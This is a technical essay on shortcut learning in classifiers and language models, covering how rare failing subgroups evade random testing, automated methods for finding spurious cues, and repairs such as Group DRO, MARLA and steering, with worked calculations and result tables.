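Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of a product's traffic and the model gets 40% of its cases wrong. The group then accounts for 0.2 percentage points (0.5% × 40%) of the overall error rate. If the model errs on 5% of everything else, its overall error rate is about 5.2%. A random test of 10,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.22 points, so it could not reliably tell 5.2% from 5%.

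A smaller sample may not contain the group. Each draw has a 0.995 probability of falling outside it, so a sample of 200 has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of containing no examples from the group. The chance that the sample contains no errors from the group is 67% (0.998²⁰⁰).

A test with no errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly ln 20 ÷ n, or about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the group's error rate is at most 5%, a tester therefore needs about 60 cases from the group with no errors, and collecting them takes about 12,000 random draws. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of this bound. When a model made no errors in a million trials, the 99% interval reached 0.00053%,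 which is 5.3/n.

Those 12,000 draws help only a tester who can recognise the group. If the model's error rate on the group is 40%, they would contain about 24 errors from the group, mixed in with about 600 others, and nothing would mark the 24 as belonging together. A tester who already knew what the group was could sample it directly and would need only ten cases, because the chance of seeing no errors among them is 0.6%.

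### Proposing patterns and testing them

*UNMASK* automates this for text classifiers, in five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but should not matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text.
2. Qwen3-32B, from another developer, checks whether the code matches the description. GPT-4o rewrites code that fails the check, and the pipeline merges near-duplicates.
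3. A statistical test selects patterns that accompany one label more often than chance would explain. The pipeline repeats the test on held-out examples.
4. The pipeline checks whether the classifier gives the associated label unusually often in conflict cases, as it should if it relies on the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the answer without seeing the intended one. A pattern passes if its removal lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with p < 0.01.

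On MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after cleaning. Testing each against three labels takes 516 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 would pass by chance even if no pattern were related to any label, so the pipeline corrects for the number of tests. It then keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns. Ten is a chosen setting, so it doesn't measure how many shortcuts the data contains.

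The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows some of them.

| Pattern | Associated answer | Share of that answer's examples | Change in BERT's probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 88.5% | −15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 9.1% | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in second sentence | Contradicts | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
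| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |

All ten patterns had passed the conflict-case check for both models. Without the edits, RoBERTa would have seemed to rely on four more patterns than the final test supported.

The overlap and negation patterns were already known. The researchers chose these two models because earlier work had established which cues they used, so the experiment is a good check of the method but weak evidence that it can find an unknown shortcut.

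The paper's conclusion that neither model exploits the strong correlation in the last row is premature. Removing the pattern changed BERT's probability about as much as removing negation words did, but the test had only 27 usable pairs, compared with 421 for negation. By the paper's own calculation, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The method is therefore least reliable for rare patterns, which a random sample is most likely to miss.

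The edits can also change the right answer by mistake. A reviewer checked 50 edited sentence pairs and, on a strict count, found this in five, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If one edit in ten changes the right answer, a classifier that responds correctly could lower the average by up to 10 points without using any shortcut. But RoBERTa received the same edits and barely reacted to three of the patterns that BERT used, so these mistakes probably don't explain BERT's reaction to those three.

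On CivilComments, the dataset of news-site comments, the pipeline reduced 1,695 proposals to ten patterns. Six of them contained identity words, which covered six of the dataset's eight labelled identities (all but male and female), although GPT-4o never saw those labels. By comparison, the ten single words most strongly associated with a label were all insults. The edits confirmed all ten patterns for both models, but the pipeline usually removed every pattern in a comment at once, so each measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of that pattern alone.

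The largest effect, 66.8 points for BERT, came from words like "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so relying on it isn't necessarily a shortcut. The edits can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person has to decide whether the classifier should use it.

Film reviews produced the clearest false leads. In two datasets, the pipeline selected 20 patterns of words like "terrible" and "superb", most of them strongly tied to the verdict. A search based on correlation alone would have reported all 20, but only 13 had enough examples to test, and none of those passed. The edits produced an average change of 0.26 points in one dataset and 0.67 in the other, presumably because they expressed the same opinion in other words and BERT still recognised it.

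The researchers also ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a set of chatbot answers labelled as preferred or rejected. Among the mathematics answers, 86% of those containing "let me help you solve this step by step" were preferred. In another part of the dataset, answers that named a Harry Potter house were preferred more often, which the researchers attribute to noise in the annotations. They did not test any model on this dataset, so these patterns are only leads.

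Every pattern has to be written as a line of code, which excludes cues like topic and style. The pipeline could search the beer reviews for particular slang words, but not for formality in general.

### Searching for clusters of failures

Another approach starts from the errors and looks for what they have in common. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins with benchmark questions that a model gets wrong. GPT-5.2 then writes new questions, using web search and Python to establish the right answers, and judges the model's responses.

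The search has two modes. One looks for topics unlike those already covered, and the other varies a question already tested, for example by changing a name or a number. To decide which question to build on next, the system scores each candidate:

score = failure rate of its variants + β × √(ln N_parent ÷ N_candidate)

N counts how often the search has expanded a question, and β sets how strongly the search favours questions it has rarely expanded. With β = 0.5 and a parent expanded 20 times, a question whose variants failed in 6 of 10 attempts scores 0.87. A question whose variants failed in 1 of 2 attempts scores 1.11, so the search expands it next, despite its lower failure rate.

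After 100 tests per benchmark, GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each failure. An embedding model turns each failed question and its description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures lie close together, and a clustering program finds the dense regions, or clusters. A language model then summarizes each cluster using typical failures from its middle and failures from its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly.

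Across 12 models and five benchmarks, the models failed on 31% to 90% of the generated questions. Huang and colleagues found 11 clusters of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2 and 4 on the existing benchmarks. The search deliberately returns to questions that cause failures, so these percentages do not estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

Five annotators checked samples of the output. They accepted 93.6% of the reference answers and agreed with every verdict by the judge. Given four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, which is good evidence that each cluster contains similar cases. Wrong reference answers could still inflate the measured failure rates of strong models. In a later comparison, GPT-5.2 failed on 29% of questions. If 6% of all questions had a wrong reference answer that GPT-5.2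 contradicted, those questions would make up about a fifth of its recorded failures.

Finding a cluster doesn't establish why the model fails there. One of GPT-5.2's clusters concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy, so its errors look more like missing knowledge than responses to a misleading cue. The pairs at the edge of a cluster resemble minimal pairs, but they can differ in several ways at once. Testing a summary properly would require using it to predict which new questions the model will fail.

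The size of a cluster is also hard to interpret. The search keeps generating variants of questions that failed, so a cluster may be large only because the search concentrated there. For the five models with published figures, 31.7% to 50.5% of the cases fell outside every cluster. Some of these may be random errors, but others may belong to rare groups of which the search found only one case.

### Failures that share an input value

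Kim and colleagues studied a more controlled setting, in which they could list every possible input. They varied the names and numbers in nine templates for school mathematics problems, which gave about 100,000 versions of each template. Three small models answered each version repeatedly, and a version counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

The failures were often concentrated on one value. In a template about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. With 84 golf balls, it answered 12 instead of 24. In another template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the ratio of sugar to water had 1 as the number of cups of water. The model converted the cup into 16 teaspoons, although the problem called for no conversion. This resembles a shortcut, since recipes that mention one cup often call for a conversion, but the 2/7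 error looks like a simple arithmetic error.

To measure concentration, the researchers compared the failures at each value of a parameter with an even spread, using the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |share of failures at a value − 1/m|

Here m is the number of possible values. If a parameter has ten values, and one of them accounts for 82% of the failures while the others share the rest equally, the distance is 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72. An even spread gives 0. For each of 17 combinations of model and template, the paper reports the most concentrated parameters, and the highest distances range from 0.21 to 0.98. The measure can overstate concentration when there are few failures. If 25 failures fall at random on 100 values, at least 75 values have none, so the distance is at least 0.75. Single values that account for over 80% of failures are more convincing evidence of concentration.

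Sampling takes less computation when failures are concentrated among certain inputs. The researchers used the cross-entropy method. They started with random inputs, identified which values were common among the failures, and drew those values more often in the next round, repeating this ten times. They always kept some share of the original mix so that every input could still be drawn.

Oversampling failures would inflate the error rate, so each failure receives a weight that corrects for it:

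estimate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ failure × (original probability ÷ new probability)

Suppose the model fails only on the group from the start of this section. If half of 200 draws come from that group instead of 0.5%, each failure has a weight of 0.005 ÷ 0.5 = 0.01. We would expect 40 failures, so the estimated overall failure rate is 40 × 0.01 ÷ 200 = 0.2%, which is correct. The standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, and random sampling would need about 25,000 draws to match it.

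The largest measured reduction in inputs was similar. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, random sampling needed 156 times as many inputs as targeted sampling to reach the same precision. That result came from majority votes over 16 answers, which filter out random errors. With votes over four answers, the reduction almost disappeared. No other combination of model and template reached a factor of 20, and in some, where failures were common and spread out, targeted sampling did not reduce the number of inputs needed.

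The method also adjusts each parameter separately, so it can miss errors that a shortcut makes only on certain combinations of values. The style rule in the beer reviews, for example, makes 25 errors on formal praise and 25 on casual complaints. Half of the errors are therefore on formal reviews and half are on positive ones, so both parameters have a distance of 0 even though every error falls in one of these two combinations.

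### When the searcher shares the blind spot

A language model that searches for another model's errors may make the same errors. If it too would tell someone to walk to a car wash to get their car washed, it is unlikely to propose that question as a test. If it does propose it, it may record "walk" as the right answer and mark the target model's mistake as correct. People who review its questions can catch the wrong answer, but they won't see the questions it never proposed.

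The risk differs between the projects. The mathematics templates largely avoid it, because a formula can supply the right answer and no language model chooses the inputs. *UNMASK* uses models from two developers to write and check its edits, though GPT-4o alone proposes the patterns. The classifiers it tested are also much older and smaller than GPT-4o, so they may share few of its blind spots. The risk is greatest for Huang and colleagues, whose main experiments use GPT-5.2 to write the questions, describe the errors and judge the answers. Web search and Python help with facts and calculations, but probably less with everyday common sense.

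Their results hint at the problem. When GPT-5.2 was tested on questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by Llama-3.3-70B, its failures formed ten clusters in each case. In the later comparison on the same four benchmarks, where GPT-5.2 apparently wrote its own questions, they formed only five. Blind spots shared by the question writer and the tested model could explain the difference, but the number of clusters can vary between runs, and a count doesn't show whether the other two models found failures that GPT-5.2 had missed. GPT-5.2 also failed more often on Llama's questions (46%) than on Claude's (32%), which may mean that Llama found more weaknesses or that it wrote more wrong reference answers.

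Even a real pattern may hardly matter in use. Its importance depends on how often the cases occur and how much harm an error does, and a developer cannot learn either from a generated question about hyperfine splitting. When a pattern is written as code, a developer can run it over conversation logs and count the matches. If it matches 0.5% of 12,000 requests, people need to check only about 60 of them. The count would still miss cases worded in ways the code does not match.

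## Attempts to remove shortcuts and what they achieved

Developers who find a subgroup on which a model fails can try to repair the model. A repair succeeds if it raises accuracy in the conflict groups without losing more accuracy elsewhere than it gains. It can fall short by lowering accuracy on ordinary cases too much, or by replacing the old shortcut with a new one.

### Training for the worst group

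Sagawa and colleagues, who measured the gaps on MultiNLI and the waterbird images, also proposed a way to close them. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) looks for the model whose worst group does best:

minimise over h: max over G of R_G(h)

As before, R_G(h) is the expected loss of model h on group G. Group DRO gives each group a weight q_G, equal at the start, and repeats four steps:

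1. Compute the model's current loss on examples from a group.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to lower the loss, with each group counting in proportion to its weight.

Ordinary training gave the beer-review model a weight of 2.94 on style and 2.20 on content. The table shows an update of all four groups at once, starting from these weights, with η = 1, a large step that makes the change easy to see.

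| Subgroup | Share of reviews | Loss | e^loss | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, casual | 47.5% | 0.044 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Positive, formal | 2.5% | 1.536 | 4.65 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Negative, formal | 47.5% | 0.044 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Negative, casual | 2.5% | 1.536 | 4.65 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The two conflict groups now have 82% of the group weight, although they contain 5% of the reviews. One gradient step of size 1 with these group weights lowers the model's weight on style to 2.37 and raises its weight on content to 2.61. The model now relies on content whenever the two disagree, so worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%, and average accuracy falls from 95% to 90%.

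The best solution under the new objective gives style a weight of zero and content a weight of 2.20. Its loss is 0.325 in every group. The average loss on the original mix was 0.119, so protecting the rare groups raises the average loss as long as the mix stays the same.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It also stops working if a large model memorises the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and step 2 hardly changes the weights. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training examples.

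### Training without group labels

Just Train Twice (2021) uses a model's own mistakes in place of group labels. Developers train a model normally, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train again with those examples repeated. In the review data, the method would work very well because the style rule's 50 mistakes are exactly the 50 conflict cases. It would work less well if the first model also made many errors for other reasons.

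Last-layer retraining keeps the features a network has learned and retrains only the final layer, which turns those features into an answer. Developers retrain this layer on data with balanced groups, or give more weight to examples with a high loss. The method assumes that the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight.

Methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose settings and decide when to stop. Gourabathina and colleagues show that worst-group accuracy can fall sharply when the labels aren't used for this tuning. Just Train Twice, one such method, had a published worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on the waterbird images when its developers tuned it with group labels. In a new test without the labels, it reached 71.2%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. On the celebrity portraits, it reached 81.1% with the labels and 48.3% without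 them, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training.

Their own method, MARLA (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation), starts with a normally trained model and a held-out fifth of the training data. For each held-out example i, let p_i be the probability the model gives to the right answer. The example's weight is

μ_i = e^(γ(1 − p_i)) ÷ Σ_j e^(γ(1 − p_j)),

where γ sets how strongly the method favours examples the model handles badly. With γ = 5, the conflict cases in the review data would have about 60% of the total weight. But 21% would go to the 0.5% of reviews in which both style and content mislead the model. A mislabelled example also gets a high weight, which Gourabathina and colleagues list as a limitation.

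The network represents each input as a list of numbers, z. MARLA uses the weights to find the k directions in which these lists vary most among the badly handled examples. It then adds a correction to the model's scores:

new scores = old scores + Aᵀ V_kᵀ z

V_k contains the k directions, and training changes only A, which has k numbers per possible answer. A starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. BERT represents a text with 768 numbers, so with three possible answers, retraining the whole final layer would adjust more than 2,300 numbers. With k = 5, the correction would adjust 15.

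The table gives results without group labels, averaged over three runs. GRACE is a registry of heart patients, MIMIC-IV contains intensive-care records, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

| Dataset | Worst group: ordinary → MARLA | Average: ordinary → MARLA |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93.3% → 94.2% | 95.1% → 95.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% → 78.2% | 80.0% → 81.0% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% → 90.1% | 84.1% → 93.7% |
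| Celebrity portraits | 57.6% → 82.8% | 95.0% → 95.2% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% → 71.6% | 85.4% → 91.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% → 69.7% | 81.0% → 81.2% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% → 75.3% | 88.6% → 79.6% |

The gain of 0.9 points on GRACE is smaller than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 1.6 points for MARLA), so it may be due to chance. The gain of 6.1 points on MIMIC-IV is more convincing. On CheXpert, the worst group gained a lot, but the average fell by 9 points. MARLA's higher average on CivilComments depends on which ordinary training result it is compared with, because ordinary training averaged 92.3% in another of the paper's tests, slightly above MARLA.

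Restricting the correction to a few directions helped. Retraining the whole final layer gave worst-group accuracy of 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on CheXpert, well below MARLA's results. In artificial data with K rare groups, each needing its own direction, MARLA fully recovered once it used K directions. Directions chosen without the error-based weights did not help, however many were used.

These seven tests of MARLA used small classifiers: BERT for text, a 50-layer network for images and a six-layer network for patient records. They don't show that MARLA would work on a large language model, especially one that writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers.

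### Groups left off the list

Gourabathina and colleagues also prove that any division of the population into two or more groups includes at least one group for which, if Group DRO's list omits it, one of two things is true. Either the ordinary model is already optimal for the remaining groups, so Group DRO need not improve on it, or some optimal Group DRO solution has a higher loss on the omitted group than the ordinary model does.

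Suppose there are two groups, and a developer trains a model only for the first, lowering that group's loss below what it is under the ordinary model. The second group's loss must then rise, because otherwise the average loss would fall, and the ordinary model already has the lowest possible average loss.

The theorem means that optimising for the listed groups does not guarantee any protection for an omitted one, though an omitted group won't necessarily suffer. In one of the paper's tests on CivilComments, the developers knew only one identity, such as Black or Muslim. The worst accuracy over all identities was 62.9% to 66.7% for Group DRO, 65.2% to 66.8% for MARLA and 48.0% for ordinary training.

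The two-group argument also applies to MARLA. If the ordinary model has the lowest possible average loss, any method that lowers the loss on one group must raise it on another. Methods that work without group labels don't need a list of groups, but they still face this tradeoff. In practice, ordinary training on limited data doesn't reach the lowest possible average loss, so it can be possible to improve several groups at once.

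### Rebalancing a topic

Developers can also change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, did this for topics such as food in restaurant reviews. If most training reviews that mention food are positive, a model may predict positive sentiment when a new review contains "Thai steak", even if those words never appeared in the training data.

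To measure this, they subtracted the model's accuracy on positive reviews without the topic from its accuracy on positive reviews with it, then did the same for negative reviews. The bias is the first difference minus the second, so it is zero if the topic changes accuracy equally on both kinds of review.

They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on three kinds of repaired data. For the first, they removed reviews until the topic was equally common with each label. For the second, they masked the ten words most strongly associated with the topic. For the third, they used ChatGPT to add the topic to reviews with the less common label. For example, it added a sentence about a small café with limited choices to a complaint about a zoo.

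Across eight topics, the average size of the bias fell from 4.9 points to about 3.4 with removal and 2.7 with the added text. Masking reduced it only to about 4.4, presumably because people can mention a topic in many ways. With the added text, average accuracy on reviews that mention the topic rose from 79.2% to 80.4%. Zhou and colleagues report similar patterns for LLaMA2 7B.

Nearly half of the total reduction came from one topic, music in film reviews, where the bias fell from 12.1 points to 4.1. For style in shoe reviews, it fell only from 11.6 to 9.2, and for colour it rose slightly. The repair may also create a new shortcut, because ChatGPT added text only to reviews with the scarcer label, so its writing style now predicts that label. A test on ordinary reviews wouldn't detect this, but it could matter if customers used ChatGPT to write reviews.

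### Warnings and fine-tuning for models that see images

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested repairs on larger models that process images and text. The researchers started with GPT-4o's errors on existing benchmarks and identified 124 kinds of misleading cue, such as an umbrella in a picture taken in sunny weather. For each kind, they generated ten new images containing the cue. They kept a kind only if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the cue than without it.

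One study compared a direct question with two other prompts. The first asked for step-by-step reasoning. The second warned the model about spurious features and told it to describe them, then answer without relying on them.

| Model | Prompt | Images with a misleading cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 48.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | Warning | 58.1% | 78.6% |
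| Llama-3.2-11B | Direct | 29.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Step by step | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Warning | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Direct | 41.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Step by step | 48.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Warning | 56.9% | 72.2% |

The ordinary questions are a separate random sample from the original benchmarks, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons between columns. The warning raised accuracy on the misleading images by 15 to 23 points and changed accuracy on ordinary questions by at most 2 points. So it didn't simply trade one kind of error for another, as some of the prompts for the car-wash problem did. But all three models still scored below 60% on the misleading images, where random guessing would score about 41%.

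*Escaping the SpuriVerse* also examined whether fine-tuning on some cues helps with others. The researchers fine-tuned the two open models on 70% of the cue types, used another 10% for validation, and tested on the rest. The "mixed" set added ordinary questions to the misleading ones.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Unseen kinds of cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | None | 39.2% | 73.4% |
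| Llama-3.2-11B | Misleading images | 79.1% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Mixed | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Misleading images | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mixed | 64.6% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning generalised to unseen cues, with gains of 34 to 40 points. The researchers suggest that the models learned to look at the whole scene. But both models lost 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions, which looking at the whole scene should not cause. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut, avoiding the most obvious answer, which was wrong in every misleading image. The researchers, however, suggest that scores fell because the models had relied on shortcuts for some of their right answers before fine-tuning.

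Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how common misleading images are. Fine-tuning Llama on misleading images gains 39.9 points on them and loses 16.6 on the rest, so the gains outweigh the losses only when misleading images make up more than 16.6 ÷ (39.9 + 16.6) ≈ 29% of the total. The threshold is also 29% for Qwen, and fine-tuning on the mixed set lowers it to 23% for both models.

Reviewers confirmed a misleading cue behind 194 of GPT-4o's errors on the source benchmarks, or 0.35% of the 55,911 questions. The true share of questions with such cues must be higher, because GPT-4o screened the errors first and may also have answered some of these questions correctly. But it would have to be more than 80 times higher to reach 29%, so this repair almost certainly does more harm than good on a similar mix of questions.

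### Filtering what the model learns from

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, try to identify the training examples that teach a shortcut. Their method calculates two quantities from each example's gradient. A is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the gradient on a separate validation set, which is 1 if both would change the model in the same direction and negative if they conflict. R is the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer, as opposed to the reasoning steps. The shortcut score and the example's weight in training are

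S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight = e^(−3S)

An example with A = 0 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.5 and keeps 22% of its normal weight. The method also edits the gradients of suspicious examples. It removes the component along the validation gradient and reduces the part that comes from the answer.

This was tested on three artificial tasks. One is to determine whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy rose from 68.8% with ordinary training to 92.5%. On problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, it rose from 19.4% to 87.9%, compared with 36.0% for Group DRO and 19.0% for Just Train Twice. Changing only the weights or only the gradients gave about 40%.

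The improvement is large, but the validation set probably explains much of it. According to the paper, 70% of the training examples followed the shortcut rule and 30% followed the true rule. Most training labels for a problem with the numbers 6 and 2 would therefore be wrong, and a model that learned the shortcut would have learned those labels correctly. But all 500 validation examples followed the true rule, and there were a quarter as many of them as training examples. The paper doesn't report how well a model trained directly on those 500 would do.

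The gradient editing is also puzzling because, if A is between 0 and 0.3, the method removes the part of the update that would improve performance on the validation set. The model had only 3.2 million weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about language models thousands of times larger.

### Correcting answers without retraining

Some methods are applied while the model is running and don't change its weights. One example is disabling a few attention heads in GPT-2, as in the actor experiment, but this requires knowing which heads carry the shortcut. The 2024 *Spurious Feature Eraser* tuned a learned prompt for CLIP at test time to make the model rely less on features such as the beach behind a spider.

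Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, developed a method that can be used without knowing the cue. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether hospital discharge notes recorded each of 16 diseases. They asked each question twice, describing the patient as male and then as female, although gender is irrelevant to these diagnoses. Changing the gender changed the answer in 25.1% of cases overall and in 53.5% for hypertension.

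A language model's layers process a text one after another, and researchers can convert the state after any layer into provisional scores for "yes" and "no". The method subtracts the "no" score from the "yes" score at an early layer and at the last one. It then follows one of three rules:

- If both layers favour the same answer and the preference grows by more than a threshold, strengthen that answer.
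- If both favour "yes" but the preference doesn't grow enough, push towards "no".
- Otherwise, leave the answer alone.

The push changes only the final scores for the two answers, so the method doesn't alter the model's internal activity, despite its name. The size of the push is proportional to the early preference. With the paper's main setting, an early lead of 1.0 for "yes" changes the final difference by 1.0. If "yes" is ahead by only 0.8 at the end, the second rule changes the answer to "no".

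The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors but made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because correct answers were far more common than errors, the net gain was only 201 correct answers among roughly 17,200 predictions, or about 1.2 percentage points. Gender still changed the answer in 21.5% of cases, so about six-sevenths of the original inconsistency remained. This rate fell to 38.0% for hypertension but rose by more than 3 points for two other diseases.

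The alternatives did worse than trajectory-guided steering, which had a net gain of 146 on a subset of the notes. Two methods that change internal activity had net gains of 3 and 19 on the same subset. Two prompts that told the model to consider only clinical facts or to be objective had net losses of 126 and 83. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 35.7% of errors but made 47.5% of right answers wrong. Some of that damage may be due to formatting, since the researchers counted a response as wrong if it didn't contain one of the permitted answers.

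The method also helped with the drug-use notes in which alcohol and smoking had misled models, correcting 78.9% of errors while making 2.7% of right answers wrong. Changing the alcohol and smoking terms affected 31.7% of answers before the correction and 16.8% afterwards. Sakib and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the method works only when the possible answers are fixed in advance.

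### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Most of these experiments measure one shortcut at a time. Li, Evtimov and colleagues argue in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that real data contain several, and that reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another. They built UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which a model must distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Neither matches in only 0.25% of these pictures.

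The table converts their results into accuracies. The "usual mix" column weights the groups as in training.

| Training | Usual mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
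| Just Train Twice, after 1 epoch | 95.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| Just Train Twice, after 2 epochs | 94.6% | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

When Group DRO had labels for the background only, accuracy rose by 9.5 points on examples where the background was misleading and fell by 17.3 points on examples where the object was misleading. Labels for the object had the opposite effect. Retraining only the last layer produced the same pattern, but more weakly. The shortcut that Just Train Twice repaired depended on how long its first model had trained, because that model relied mainly on the background after one epoch (one pass through the data) and had begun to rely more on the object by the second.

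The pattern is clear, but it can appear even if the model doesn't rely more heavily on the second cue. Suppose the beer reviews had a second cue that was also right 95% of the time. Each cue would have a weight of 2.94, and content would have a weight of 2.20. When the cues disagree, they cancel out and content determines the answer, so the model is right 90% of the time. If a repair removes the first cue, the second outweighs content, and accuracy falls to 0% wherever the second cue misleads. The second cue's weight hasn't changed, but the first cue is no longer there to offset it.

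Every repair in the table also improved accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO raised it from 28.4% to about 40% even with labels for only one cue. Accuracy fell in the groups where a single cue is misleading, which are 19 times as common as the group where both are.

Labelling both cues raised accuracy on the worst group to 75.2% but lowered it by 6 points on the usual mix. Li and colleagues found a better solution, the Last Layer Ensemble. They altered pictures, for example by swapping backgrounds between the two types of car, and trained a separate final layer for each kind of alteration. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture contains and combines the layers' answers accordingly. This doesn't require labelling the cues in each picture, but developers have to know the cues and be able to alter them, which is easier for a background than for the politeness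 or formality of a text.

Li and colleagues also report the problem on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark, and models had learned to associate the two. Training on pictures with altered textures increased the effect of a watermark on accuracy for cartons from 30 percentage points to 36. This is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures of each kind of object, so the increase amounts to three pictures.

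### What each repair costs

The changes in average accuracy below come from different datasets and models, so they indicate the kind of cost and don't rank the methods.

| Repair | Change in average accuracy | Information needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | −6.0 points on UrbanCars with both labels | A group label for every training example | Full training |
| Just Train Twice | −1.7 to −3.0 on UrbanCars | None in training, but group labels help with tuning | Two rounds of training |
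| MARLA | −9.0 to +9.6 over seven datasets | Right answers for held-out examples | Internal representations and final scores |
| Rebalancing with ChatGPT text | +1.1 on texts with the topic, little change on others | A known topic and labels for it | Fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on misleading images | −14.0 to −16.6 on ordinary questions | Many verified examples of misleading cues | Fine-tuning |
| Gradient-based filtering | +23.7 on artificial tasks | A validation set where the shortcut fails | Full training with a gradient for each example |
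| Trajectory-guided steering | About +1.2 on discharge notes | Fixed answers and some labelled cases for tuning | Scores at each layer |
| Warning prompt | −1.9 to +1.9 on ordinary questions | None | Ordinary use |

A hospital or business that uses a commercial model through its public interface usually can't see the model's internal states or change its weights freely. It can always use the warning prompt, and it may be able to fine-tune the model if the provider offers that service. The provider can use the other repairs but may not know which groups matter to each customer. A hospital could help by supplying test cases, including ordinary ones to check whether a repair has made the model worse at its usual work.
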